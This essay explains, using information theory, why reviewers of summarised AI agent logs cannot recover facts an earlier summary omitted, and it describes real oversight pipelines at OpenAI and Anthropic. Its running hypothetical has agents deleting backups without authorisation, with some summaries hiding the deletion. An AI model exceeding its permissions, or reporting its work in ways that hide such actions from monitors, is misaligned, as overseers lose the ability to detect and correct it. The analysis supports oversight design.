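# Information loss in staged AI pipelines: why a later reviewer cannot recover what an earlier summary left out

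## What is a staged AI pipeline, and what does the last reviewer see?

In a staged AI pipeline, each stage works on the output of the stage before it. The source record is the full original material, such as the log of a program's actions, a patient's hospital file or several hundred customer conversations. Often an early stage shortens this record. A summariser is a model or person that replaces it with a shorter text, while a filter passes on some items whole and drops the others. The downstream reviewer is the model or person who judges the case from what the earlier stages passed on.

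Such arrangements are older than AI. Family doctors, for example, have long relied on discharge letters from hospitals. They have become far more common now that language models can summarise almost any text and AI systems produce records too long for anyone to read. The last reviewer may be very capable and still lack a fact that an earlier stage left out. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that even a highly skilled reviewer cannot recover such a fact without some other access to the record.

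### Language models, agents and context windows

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a large language model as an AI model that learns from large amounts of text and performs language tasks such as generating, translating or summarising. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text it takes in on one occasion is its context, and its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a window of one million tokens for that model and 200,000 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

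An AI agent is a program that uses such a model to carry out a task. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that most current agents share. The agent sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web. The model replies with a request to use one of them. The agent carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, and the loop ends when a reply contains no further request. A single user message can start dozens of these rounds. The definition of an agent in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes doing all this with little or no human oversight. One run of an agent is called a session, and its log contains the user's messages, the model's replies, the tool requests and the results.

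### Why the whole record rarely reaches the reviewer

The most obvious reason to use stages is length. A session log can be too long to fit in any model's context window. Even when it fits, models reason less well as their input grows. Researchers call this context rot, and it often makes the useful input length much shorter than the official limit.

Tirmazi and colleagues calculate the cost of a single 100,000-token summary of a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history. At Claude Fable 5's rates of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the call costs $8 for the input and $5 for the output. Writing the summary alone takes about 26 minutes at about 65 tokens a second. Prices have since fallen, and at the rates of $8 and $40 given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the same call would cost $10.40. Few developers would pay that much or wait that long every time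 a new question came up. Most agents therefore carry the summary forward and work from it, so the later stages do not receive the full history, even though it is usually still in storage.

People read more slowly than models, and *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) treats reading every transcript in a large dataset as impractical. It recommends sampling, either at random or by signs of trouble such as error messages and runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps. It suggests reading only the start and end of some transcripts. Software developers seem to read less in daily work. The participants in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents' logs in real time. For small tasks, they often checked only the final output, and they noticed problems through rough cues such as an unusually long run.

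Giving people the complete log does not solve this. *HANSEL* (2026) points out that a full log gives abandoned searches and failed clicks the same prominence as the steps that mattered, and readers struggle to know where to look. This is why there is demand for log summaries, which *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, describes as a way for engineers to quickly understand what happened.

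### Summarise, then decide

In the simplest staged pipeline, one stage writes a summary and the next makes a decision from it. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) finds this pattern in many current AI products. A smaller model, the compressor, condenses a long input into a short text, and a larger model, the predictor, answers from that text. This saves money because the cheaper model does most of the reading.

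The predictor receives only the question and the compressor's text. It has no list of the passages the compressor left out, and it cannot tell whether a summary with little detail covers a document fully or omits most of it.

Summarising is harder when the summariser isn't given the question in advance. He and colleagues gave the summariser a particular question before it wrote each summary. Tirmazi and colleagues study the harder case, in which the summary is final before anyone asks a question. They look at context compaction, where a summary replaces an agent's earlier conversation once the context window fills up. Oversight often resembles this case, because an investigator may ask a question months later that nobody had in mind when the summary was written.

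Hospital summaries are an example of a staged pipeline without agents. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, turn emergency doctors' notes into the kind of summary that goes to a patient's next doctor. The notes were about 800 words long and GPT-4's summaries about 235, so a doctor who received only the summary would treat the patient based on about 235 words.

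### Filter, then review

A filter chooses which parts of the record go forward without changing their wording. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a large working example, the company's system for catching misbehaviour by its own AI agents, which has four automated layers followed by human responders. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the first layer is a set of activation probes, classifiers that need little compute and look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. Activity that the probes flag goes to a second layer, where another AI model examines the agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use. If that reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigative agent can pull up transcripts from across the session and reconstruct what happened.

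The second layer thus receives original material, which can be quite detailed for a flagged case. OpenAI sends it only a random 5% of the activity that the probes passed as harmless, to catch what they missed. Training runs of the most advanced models and the company's internal use of its coding agent Codex skip the probes and go straight to the model-based reviewer. In an earlier system with fewer steps, a single model reviewed sessions after they had ended and sent the suspicious ones to people, as Tarre (2026) reported in March in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*.

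Theoretical work by Tirmazi and colleagues also distinguishes filters from summarisers, calling the two methods selection and generation. Selection keeps some of the original items, up to a fixed limit, while generation can produce any message of a limited length. Generation is more flexible, and they prove that it needs strictly less space for some sets of questions. The advantage of selection is that every item that gets through is genuine, so the reviewer has to worry about missing items but not false ones.

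Some filtering is unintended. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) examined an agent that diagnoses faults from the activity records of a Linux system. The harness, meaning the code around the model, cut off long tool results at a fixed number of characters. Over 720 runs it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, although the fullest prompt took up less than 6% of the context window. Whether a field survived depended on its position in the result. Within the cut results, one field reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in 4.7%.

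Sehgal and colleagues add that an agent's run log normally records what a tool delivered to the model, which may be less than the tool produced. A reviewer who reads the entire log may therefore still be seeing filtered output, even if nobody thought of that step as a filter.

Filters and summarisers also often work in sequence. *LLM4Log* notes that the quality of a log summary often depends on which parts of the log an earlier step selected, rather than on how well the model writes.

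### Summaries of summaries

A third kind of pipeline runs the summariser on its own output. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic watched for abuse of a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. Some abuse is visible only across many interactions. For example, a single request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the page or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers.

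The monitoring system worked in two steps. It first reduced each interaction, which could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a summary of a few hundred tokens. It then condensed up to hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a single report on how that user was using the feature. The report included a harm rating and references to representative interactions.

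The human reviewer started with that report, and the harm ratings determined which reports went to people. Reviewers read the original interactions only if they agreed that the report pointed to a likely violation. They then read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. If a user's report looked harmless, the procedure did not call for anyone to open the conversations. A fact from one conversation had to survive two rounds of condensing to reach a person, and in the second round it had to fit alongside facts from hundreds of other conversations.

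### Omission, distortion and invention

A summary can omit a fact, distort it, or invent one that the record does not contain. Williams and colleagues count an error as an inaccuracy when the original note contradicts the summary, and as a hallucination when the summary contains something for which the note has no correct value. One summary distorted the result of an eye-movement test, giving it as positive when it was negative. Another invented follow-up appointments with two specialists whom the note never mentioned. A third omitted the concern that the patient had taken an overdose of Tylenol. Singh, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, similarly sort errors in the discharge summaries of newborn babies into omissions, contradictions and unsupported assertions.

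Studies label errors differently. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, an AI summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as severe when the chart listed it as moderate. The study classifies this as a hallucination. Under the test Williams and colleagues use, it would be an inaccuracy because the chart contained the correct value.

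Omission is the main concern here, partly because it is common. The ten physicians in the chart-review study reported missing information more often than hallucinations. He and colleagues found that omissions made up 63.7% of their compressors' errors. In 33.3% of the errors, the text held no answer, and in 30.4% it lacked details that the answer required. The other 36.3% were texts with a wrong answer. Those compressors were small models, much weaker than the best now available, so the proportions may not hold for stronger models.

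The better reason is that omissions are hard to catch. A reader who doubts a claim in the summary can check it against the record, but a missing fact leaves no claim to check. Omissions and false statements overlap in practice. *HANSEL* gives the example of a web agent whose summary reports a product that meets all the user's requirements, when the agent had failed to apply the right filters and had missed a product that qualified. That summary makes a false statement and omits a fact, and the user can discover either only by going back to what the agent did.

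### Ten thousand sessions

Suppose a company has the logs of 10,000 agent sessions, and in 100 of them the agent deleted something without authorisation. Each of those 100 logs records the deletion in full. Developers test for this kind of behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists evaluations of whether agents take destructive actions or exceed their permissions.

A summariser writes a short summary of every session, and a reviewer who reads only the summaries has to pick out the sessions that need investigation. Of the 100 sessions with an unauthorised deletion, 70 have summaries that mention it. The other 30 summaries leave it out and read like summaries of clean sessions. No summary of a clean session mentions an unauthorised deletion, so omission is the only fault in the example.

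Suppose that in one of the 30 sessions the agent tidied a project folder, deleted the customer's backups while doing so, and then ran the tests, which passed. The summary is "The agent tidied the project folder and all tests passed." This is true, but it would also be true if the agent had left the backups alone. The two logs would differ but have the same summary, so nobody who has only the summary can tell which log it came from.

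Information, in the informal sense, is this ability to tell cases apart, and it is always about a particular question. The 30 summaries may be enough to tell a database job from a website job, or a finished task from an abandoned one, but the reviewer cannot use them to tell in which sessions the agent deleted something without permission.

The condition that the 30 summaries read like the others is strict. If they tended to run a little longer, or used a vague phrase such as "cleaned up" more often, they would still carry some information about the deletions, and an alert reviewer could learn to notice it. In the example they have no such trait, so the reviewer can investigate all 70 sessions whose summaries mention a deletion and still have no reason to open any of the other 30 before a clean one.

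## Why can no later stage regain what an earlier stage removed?

In the example of the 10,000 agent sessions, a reviewer who has just the summaries can find the 30 unmentioned deletions only by luck, no matter how skilled the reviewer is. This can be proved in a few lines with information theory. The proof needs a measure of how much a text reveals about a question.

### Entropy and mutual information

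Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. Let Y be the fact that someone wants to know, such as how a coin landed. If each possible answer y has probability p(y), the entropy of Y is

H(Y) = Σ p(y) · log₂(1/p(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The term log₂(1/p) is large for unlikely answers and zero for certain ones, so entropy is the average surprise on learning the answer. Its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses heads is usually right.

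Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after someone has seen X. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty that X brings:

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in the next room and calls out the result, and the listener mishears one call in ten. After the call, the listener is 90% sure how the coin landed. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, as with the bent coin, so the call provided 0.53 bits.

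The listener then passes the result to a second person, who also mishears one call in ten. Both hear correctly 81% of the time, and their errors cancel out 1% of the time, so the second person ends up with the right answer 82% of the time. This leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty, so the second person has only 0.32 bits of information about the coin. They cannot get back to the first listener's 0.53 bits by thinking harder about the message.

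The proof also uses conditional mutual information, I(Y;X|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z). This is how much someone who already has Z would still learn about Y from X.

### The data processing inequality

From here on, Y is the truth that the reviewer has to judge, X is the source record and Z is the summary. The three form a chain, Y → X → Z, if the summariser works from the record alone. Formally, once X is known, Z and Y are independent. The summariser may be careless, biased or brilliant, and it may choose its words partly at random, as language models usually do. It only has to lack any other source of knowledge about the case. The data processing inequality is the theorem that in such a chain

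I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;Z).

The four-step proof uses the chain rule, which splits the information that two texts, X and Z, provide about Y into what X provides and what Z adds. By definition, I(Y;X,Z) is H(Y) − H(Y|X,Z). Subtracting and adding H(Y|X) gives the two parts, H(Y) − H(Y|X) and H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z).

1. Start with the record and add the summary: I(Y;X,Z) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;Z|X).
2. Someone who has the record learns nothing more about the case from a summary of it, so I(Y;Z|X) = 0. This leaves I(Y;X,Z) = I(Y;X).
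3. Start with the summary and add the record: I(Y;X,Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X|Z).
4. Steps 2 and 3 give the same quantity, so I(Y;X) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X|Z).

An extra observation cannot raise uncertainty on average, so conditional mutual information is never negative, and the inequality follows. Step 4 also gives the exact size of the loss, I(Y;X|Z), which is the information about the case that is in the record but not in the summary.

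The reviewer's verdict, V, extends the chain to Y → X → Z → V, and applying the theorem again gives I(Y;V) ≤ I(Y;Z). The proof does not depend on the reviewer's intelligence, training or computing power. Xie's *Lecture 4*, notes for an information theory course at Duke University, sums up the theorem as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." The proof's one assumption about the reviewer is that the verdict depends on the case only through the summary. This assumption fails if the reviewer has side information, meaning any knowledge of the case that did not come through the summary.

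Computer scientists use the same reasoning to protect privacy. Differential privacy adds random noise to published statistics so that no single person's data has much effect on the result. Its post-processing guarantee is that nobody can weaken this protection by doing further calculations on the published figures alone. Although the guarantee limits ratios of probabilities instead of average bits, it holds for the same reason, because anything computed from the published figures depends on people's data only through those figures.

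### When a summary loses nothing

The loss is zero when I(Y;X|Z) = 0, meaning that someone who has the summary would learn nothing more about Y from the record. Such a summary is called sufficient. R. A. Fisher introduced and named the concept in 1922, according to the bibliography *Sufficient Statistics*. Parmigiani's *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (2012) credits Blackwell with showing in 1947 that it is rational to summarise data this way.

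The standard example, given in Xie's notes and Tulsiani's *Information and Coding Theory* (2025), is a coin of unknown bias. If someone tosses it 100 times, the number of heads is a sufficient summary for estimating the bias. Given 60 heads, every order of 60 heads and 40 tails is equally likely whatever the bias, so the order adds no information about it. Recording the count takes fewer than 7 bits, compared with 100 for the full sequence.

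The count is sufficient only for that question. A reader who has only the count cannot tell how the 17th toss landed. The count is also sufficient only if we assume that all the tosses used the same coin. If someone might have swapped coins halfway through, the order of the results matters too.

A summary's length is a poor guide to how much it has lost. In the example of the agent sessions, a one-word summary, "deletion" or "clean", would be enough if the summariser always chose the right word. The summariser could leave out hundreds of thousands of tokens of file listings and test results without any loss, because none of them would change the answer.

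A summariser cannot ensure that a summary is sufficient by checking the details of a record one at a time. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes an example with two agents. One knows which type of connector a customer ordered, and the other knows which type the company delivered. There are two types, both equally likely. If the agents exchange the types, they know at once whether the order was right. If each instead reports the probability of a match given what it knows, both report 50%, whatever they have seen. Both reports are correct, but together they contain no information about the answer. Each fact alone carries 0 bits about the match, and the two together carry 1 bit.

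Something similar can happen in a session log. One line shows that the agent deleted a folder, and a message from an hour earlier shows that the user wanted it left alone. Each line may look routine on its own, but a summariser that drops either one removes the evidence that the deletion was unauthorised.

Chu and Shen also tested a harder version of the connector problem, in which an order had to match a product on several properties. When language models exchanged probabilities and a formula combined them, the result was right in 44 of 60 cases. When a final model received the product details instead, it was right in all 60. Two of the three models gave exactly correct probabilities, so their errors came entirely from the information a probability leaves out.

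### The ceiling in the example

The same quantities can be worked out for the 10,000 sessions. Y is now the answer to one question: did the agent delete something without authorisation in this session? Only 1% of sessions are bad, so the entropy of Y is

0.01 · log₂(100) + 0.99 · log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.081 bits.

The uncertainty is only 0.081 bits because "clean" is nearly always the right guess. The source record fully determines the answer, so it contains all 0.081 bits of information.

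A summary that mentions a deletion also leaves no uncertainty about whether one occurred. The other 9,930 summaries include 30 from bad sessions, so each has a 0.30% chance of hiding a deletion, which corresponds to an entropy of about 0.0296 bits. Averaged over all 10,000 sessions, the remaining uncertainty is 0.993 × 0.0296, or about 0.029 bits. The summary therefore retains 0.081 − 0.029, or about 0.051 bits when calculated from unrounded values, and loses the other 0.029 bits.

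What the company cares about is how many deletions the reviewer finds. Clearly the reviewer should flag the 70 sessions whose summaries mention one. Suppose the reviewer also flags a fraction f of the 9,930 unremarkable summaries, using any method at all. The method can respond only to the text, and in the example the text of the 30 summaries follows the same pattern as that of the clean ones. On average, then, it picks out the same fraction f of the 30 as of the clean sessions. The share of bad sessions that the reviewer catches is

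0.7 + 0.3f.

If the summariser retains a share r of the deletions (the retention rate), the ceiling is r + (1 − r)f. The fraction f is also the false-alarm rate, the share of clean sessions that the reviewer flags by mistake.

| Unremarkable summaries flagged (f) | Sessions flagged in total | Deletions caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 70 |
| 1% | 169 | 70.3 |
| 10% | 1,063 | 73 |
| 50% | 5,035 | 85 |
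| 100% | 10,000 | 100 |

A reviewer can reach 85 deletions only by flagging half of everything. The same table applies to a cleverer reviewer, since the calculation allowed for any method of choosing. A poor reviewer can do worse, for example by overlooking some of the 70 mentions. A better reviewer can avoid such mistakes but can't improve on the results in the table, because there is no further information to use.

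Adding reviewers does not help either. If ten reviewers read the same summaries, their combined verdicts are still based only on those summaries, so the theorem applies to them too. Suppose each reviewer flags a random 1% of the unremarkable summaries, and the company investigates every session flagged at least once. It will investigate about 950 of these sessions and catch, on average, 2.9 of the 30 hidden deletions. One reviewer who flagged 950 at random would do equally well. If all ten agree that a session with an unremarkable summary is clean, the chance that it hides a deletion is still 0.30%, because their agreement adds no information beyond what one careful reader would get from the summary.

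Fano's inequality, which Xie and Tulsiani both derive from the same ideas, gives a lower limit on the reviewer's error rate based on the missing bits. For a yes-or-no question, it requires h(e) to be at least H(Y|Z), where e is the probability that the reviewer's verdict is wrong and h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. Here H(Y|Z) is 0.029 bits, so e is at least 0.2996%, or just under 30 wrong verdicts in 10,000. The reviewer who flags exactly the 70 mentioned deletions makes 30 mistakes, which is almost the minimum possible.

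### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

Counting mistakes treats a missed deletion and a false alarm as equally bad, which few companies would do. A reviewer who called every session clean would be wrong in only 1% of cases. Measuring information in bits has a similar weakness, because it averages over all sessions without regard to how bad each mistake is. Blackwell's work in the early 1950s gives a stronger result that holds for any weighting of the mistakes.

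In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) defines an experiment as anything that produces an observation whose probabilities depend on the truth. Reading a source record and reading a summary are both experiments in this sense. A decision problem is any list of possible actions, with a loss for each action under each possible truth. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person can use it to achieve any pattern of expected losses that they could achieve with the other.

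That definition seems to require checking infinitely many problems. Blackwell's theorem shows that it is enough to check whether someone could produce the less informative observation by processing the more informative one, possibly with added randomness. QuantEcon's lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* calls the result of such processing a garbling. Every summary, however good, is a garbling of the record it was made from.

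One direction of the theorem holds because a person who has the record can have the same summariser write the summary, and then decide exactly as a reader of the summary would. The person with the record can therefore never be worse off, however much each kind of error matters. A person with only the summary cannot reconstruct the record, because very different records can have the same summary.

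The converse also holds but is harder to prove. If one observation is at least as good as another in every decision problem, then the other must be a garbling of it. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for two possible truths, which covers any yes-or-no question, such as the one about deletions. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he gave a proof that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes, and noted that with two possible truths the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. The formula r + (1 − r)f allows this comparison here. It gives the best detection rate a reader of the summary can have at each false-alarm rate f, while a reader of the full record can have a detection rate of 100% with no false alarms.

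QuantEcon also describes the difference in terms of beliefs. Before reading anything, a reviewer should put the chance of a deletion at 1%. The full record moves that belief to either 0% or 100%. A summary moves it to 100% in 70 cases and to 0.30% in the other 9,930. Both sets of beliefs average 1%, but the record spreads them further apart, and decisions improve as beliefs move away from 1%.

The theorem always ranks a record above its summary, but it often cannot rank two summaries of the same record. Suppose a second summariser mentions a possible deletion in all 100 bad sessions and also, wrongly, in 1,000 clean ones. Its summaries hold only about 0.032 bits about Y, compared with 0.051 for the original summariser. A team with time to investigate 70 sessions should prefer the original, because it would find 70 deletions that way and only about six with the second. A company that has to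 find every deletion should prefer the second, even though its summaries hold fewer bits, because the company would have to investigate only 1,100 sessions instead of all 10,000.

### Teams of agents

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, apply this reasoning to language-model agents that share a task. In the March version, they describe the system as a network without loops. Each agent sees some of the evidence, receives messages from earlier agents and sends on a message of limited length, and the last agent decides. They prove that no such network can do better than a single ideal decision maker who sees all the same evidence.

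The imitation argument applies here too, since the ideal decision maker could simulate the whole network and make the same decision. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) notes that the result holds for any network of this kind and for a wide range of loss functions.

The theorem concerns an ideal decision maker, which reads everything, forgets nothing and draws every correct conclusion. A real model with an overfull context window falls short of that, and a team of real models may well beat it. So the theorem does not settle whether one agent or several will work better in practice, but it does show that dividing up the work cannot create new evidence.

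A further theorem by Ao and colleagues shows that if all the agents start from the same evidence, designing the network reduces to choosing how to compress that evidence for the agent that decides. Adding roles such as planner, critic or coordinator does not change the best achievable result unless it changes the information that reaches that agent.

They also work out the size of the gap between the network and the ideal decision maker. It depends on how one scores the decisions. Under logarithmic loss, a forecaster who gave probability q to what turned out to be true pays a penalty of log₂(1/q). The best forecaster with only the summary pays H(Y|Z) on average, and the best forecaster with the record pays H(Y|X). Because the summary adds nothing to the record, H(Y|X) equals H(Y|X,Z), so the difference is

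H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z) = I(Y;X|Z).

This is the same conditional mutual information that measured the loss in the proof of the data processing inequality, so we can measure the lost information as a penalty by scoring forecasts.

In the example, the penalty is about 294 bits over the 10,000 sessions. When a summary is unremarkable, the best forecast is a 0.30% chance of a deletion. This forecast adds 8.4 bits to the penalty for each of the 30 hidden deletions, or 251 bits in all. The other 43 bits come from the 9,900 clean sessions, where the forecast still allows a small chance of a deletion that the full log would have ruled out. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the penalty is the average squared difference between the forecast from the summary and the forecast from the record.

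Chu and Shen checked the logarithmic formula with real models. They gave each of two agents a noisy sensor reading and one digit of a code, and the digits were useful only together. The agents then reported probabilities, as in the connector example. Across nine versions of the task, the predicted penalties were within 0.020 nats of those for the model Qwen3.5-27B (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The smaller Qwen3.5-9B deviated more because it made mistakes in estimating probabilities and in using the full evidence. These tasks were artificial, with known probabilities. The penalty is much harder to calculate for an ordinary log and summary, because nobody knows the exact probabilities.

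### A relay of models

Ao and colleagues tested gpt-4.1-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, on 200 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question. Working alone and directly from the question, the model answered 90.7% correctly. In the relay, the first agent saw the question and wrote an analysis for the next agent. Later agents saw only the message from the agent before them, and the last one chose an answer. Accuracy was 41.2% with two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, slightly below the 25% expected from blind guessing.

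The large drop overstates what an ordinary summary would lose. In the three-agent relay, the prompt told the first agent to write two or three paragraphs on what the question was asking and which fields of knowledge it involved, without answering it. The prompt did not tell the agent to copy the four answer options. If the analysis left them out, the last agent had to choose a letter without knowing which option each letter stood for.

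The slightly higher score with three agents than with two is also consistent with the theorem. The inequality limits the information in a message, but a model may use more or less of that information depending on how the work is set up. In one of Chu and Shen's tests, the final model received a complete table of 1,024 entries but gave the right answer in only 22 of 25 cases. With a larger allowance for reasoning, it got all 25 right. Accuracy in a relay therefore depends on both how much information the messages lose and how much of the remaining information the models use.

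On a subset of 50 questions, the three-agent relay scored 58.1% when the agents wrote prose and 75.2% when they passed on four numbers, one probability for each option. The four numbers are far shorter than three paragraphs, but they are close to a sufficient summary for an agent that only has to pick an option. The first agent could form useful probabilities because it had seen the whole question, whereas in the connector example probabilities lost everything because neither agent had seen enough to form a useful one.

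The last group of tests concerned a corollary by Ao and colleagues that an extra step can improve the best achievable decision only if it brings in a relevant signal from outside. An agent that critiques its own conclusion by rereading the same message brings in no such signal, although rereading may help a real model that missed something the first time. Consistent with the corollary, access to Wikipedia did not help gpt-4.1-mini on the MMLU questions, where it scored 87.2% with the tool and 90.7% without. On questions about 200 invented entities, which the model could not have known about, a lookup tool raised accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7%. The test's design nearly guaranteed that second result, so it illustrates the corollary more than it tests it.

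### When to send a case to a person

Ao and colleagues also derive a rule that the system should escalate a case to human review when the expected loss from deciding it automatically is greater than the expected loss from review, including the cost of the reviewer's time.

In the example, suppose a person can check a full log for $20 and will always notice an unauthorised deletion. If an undiscovered deletion costs the company $5,000, leaving a session with an unremarkable summary unchecked has an expected cost of 0.30% of $5,000, or about $15. That is less than the $20 check, so the rule is to leave the session unchecked. If an undiscovered deletion costs $10,000, the expected cost is about $30 and a person should check the session. The break-even point is a deletion that costs $6,620.

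An escalation rule works from the risk that the automated stage can see, and a deletion missing from the summary does not raise that risk. All 9,930 unremarkable summaries carry the same visible risk, so the rule treats them all the same way. The company should have a person check either all of them or none, because nothing in the summaries shows which cases are doubtful.

In November, Ao and colleagues published a revised version of the paper, which is about what a short report should contain if its reader can check individual facts in the source. One of their models has a set of services, each either available or not, and a single backup hidden in one of many places. With ten services and 1,024 possible places, a 10-bit report has room for either the availability of all ten services or the location of the backup. Only about 4.5% of requests are for the backup.

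If the reader must answer immediately, the best report lists the ten services and fails in about 4.5% of cases. But when a request for the backup comes in, finding it can take 1,023 checks of the source. A report that gives the backup's location fails in almost half of cases when the reader must answer immediately, but a reader who can check the source needs only one check to answer any request correctly. The difference shrinks if the reader can easily reread the whole source in one go instead of checking one fact at a time. When rereading takes a lot of work, the summary that produces the most correct answers on its own can be the worse choice for a reviewer who can go back to the source.

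## When can a reviewer get the missing detail back, or judge better from a summary?

The data processing inequality sets a limit for an ideal reader who has only the summary. Real reviewers can often open the log or ask someone who was there. They also have limited time, attention and computing power, so they are never ideal readers.

### A second route to the case

A reviewer's side information, W, may be the stored log, a witness, an alert from another system, or a file that an AI agent rereads from disk after context compaction. With side information, the chain rule gives

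I(Y;Z,W) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;W|Z).

The last term is what W adds for someone who has already read the summary. The theorem still holds, but the limit on the verdict is now I(Y;Z,W). If W is part of the source record, this limit cannot exceed I(Y;X), the information in the whole record. A witness who saw something missing from the record can raise the limit above I(Y;X).

Suppose the company with the 10,000 agent sessions also has a storage service that lists every session in which an agent deleted backups. The list includes 200 of the 9,930 sessions with unremarkable summaries. The user had asked for the deletion in 180 of these, and nobody had in the other 20. The list does not show which deletions were requested, so the reviewer opens all 200 logs and finds the 20. Together with the 70 deletions that the summaries mention, that makes 90 out of 100. If the reviewer instead opened 200 of the unremarkable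 sessions at random, they would find 0.6 deletions on average. Before the reviewer opens any log, the list already cuts the remaining uncertainty over all the sessions from 294 bits to about 208.

The summariser's answer to a follow-up question is side information if the summariser still has the record, because the answer can then include details the summary left out. A summariser that has kept only its own summary can only reword it.

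In *RASPER*, Hadizadeh Moghaddam, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues (2026) predicted whether patients would return to hospital. Their predictor received summaries of the discharge notes and, separately, the standard codes for each patient's diagnoses, medications and procedures. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a random patient who returned than to one who did not, so guessing scores 0.5. On one hospital database, the system scored 0.704 with the codes and 0.661 without them.

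A second route to the missing detail helps only if the reviewer uses it. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) had eight physicians answer 19 questions about each of eight heart-failure patients. For some patients they had only the record, and for others they also had an AI summary with references to the notes. When they had both, they relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of the questions. They answered 86.7% correctly with both and 88.1% with the record alone, a difference that chance could explain, so relying on the summary did no visible harm. However, unexpected questions would have been a harder test, because the summaries followed a template of what doctors need to know about heart failure and the questions were also about heart failure.

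### Inference and recovery

Reviewers often fill a gap from general knowledge. If a summary contains the misprint "bac_up", anyone who knows English can restore the missing letter. Only "backup" fits the remaining letters, so no information was lost.

A summary usually fits more than one record. Suppose a hospital doctor's letter says that a patient recovered from a chest infection after taking an antibiotic, but doesn't name the drug. Of 100 patients with this same letter, 90 received amoxicillin, and the other 10, who are allergic to penicillin, received doxycycline. A family doctor who has only the letter will be right most often by assuming amoxicillin, but will then be wrong about all 10 allergic patients, whom amoxicillin could harm. Guessing doxycycline at random one time in ten would lower the number of correct guesses from 90 to 82 on average.

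The same argument works for any summary. If two records have the same summary but differ in the missing detail, a reviewer who reconstructs the detail from the summary gives the same answer for both, and at least one of those answers is wrong. *Observers, Symmetries, and the Hierarchy of Language Classes* (2026) makes the same point about computation: if two inputs look identical to an observer but need different answers, no machine that receives only the observation can be right about both, whatever its computing power. The paper calls this structural blindness and distinguishes it from computational hardness, where the input determines the answer but working it out takes too long.

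Expert knowledge does not raise the limit, because the ideal reviewer in the theorem already knows every relevant probability, such as the 0.30% chance that an unremarkable summary omits a deletion.

People and models also fill gaps with what usually happens, so a reviewer who guesses at a missing detail may miss the unusual cases that oversight is mostly meant to find. If the reviewer then reports the guess as fact, the next reader cannot tell it from a detail that came from the record.

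### Usable information

Mutual information counts everything that a reader with unlimited time and computing power could extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced this ideal reader with a limited one. Let F be the set of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. Each rule f takes an input x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer y. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is the average penalty under the best rule in the set:

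H_F(Y|X) = the smallest average of log₂(1/f[x](y)) for any f in F.

Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with the best prediction that the reader can make without any input:

I_F(X→Y) = H_F(Y|no input) − H_F(Y|X).

Xu and colleagues call this predictive V-information, where V is the set of rules. They require that the reader can always ignore the input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information.

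Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted message encrypted with RSA. Someone with unlimited computing power could break the encryption, so the encrypted and decrypted texts have the same mutual information with the sender's plans. But an ordinary reader can learn almost nothing about those plans from the message until it is decrypted.

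A summary can help in the same way. Suppose a reviewer has time to read only the first tenth of each of the 10,000 logs, and deletions are equally likely to occur at any point in a log. This reviewer would see 10 of the 100 deletions in the logs, but 70 in the summaries. The logs contain 0.081 bits per session about the deletions, but this reviewer can use only 0.007. The summaries contain 0.051 bits, all of which the reviewer can use. The summaries are better here because the summariser read the parts of the logs that the reviewer had no time to read.

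The 30 omitted deletions stay out of reach. For any limited reader who at least knows how common deletions are,

I_F(Z→Y) ≤ I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X).

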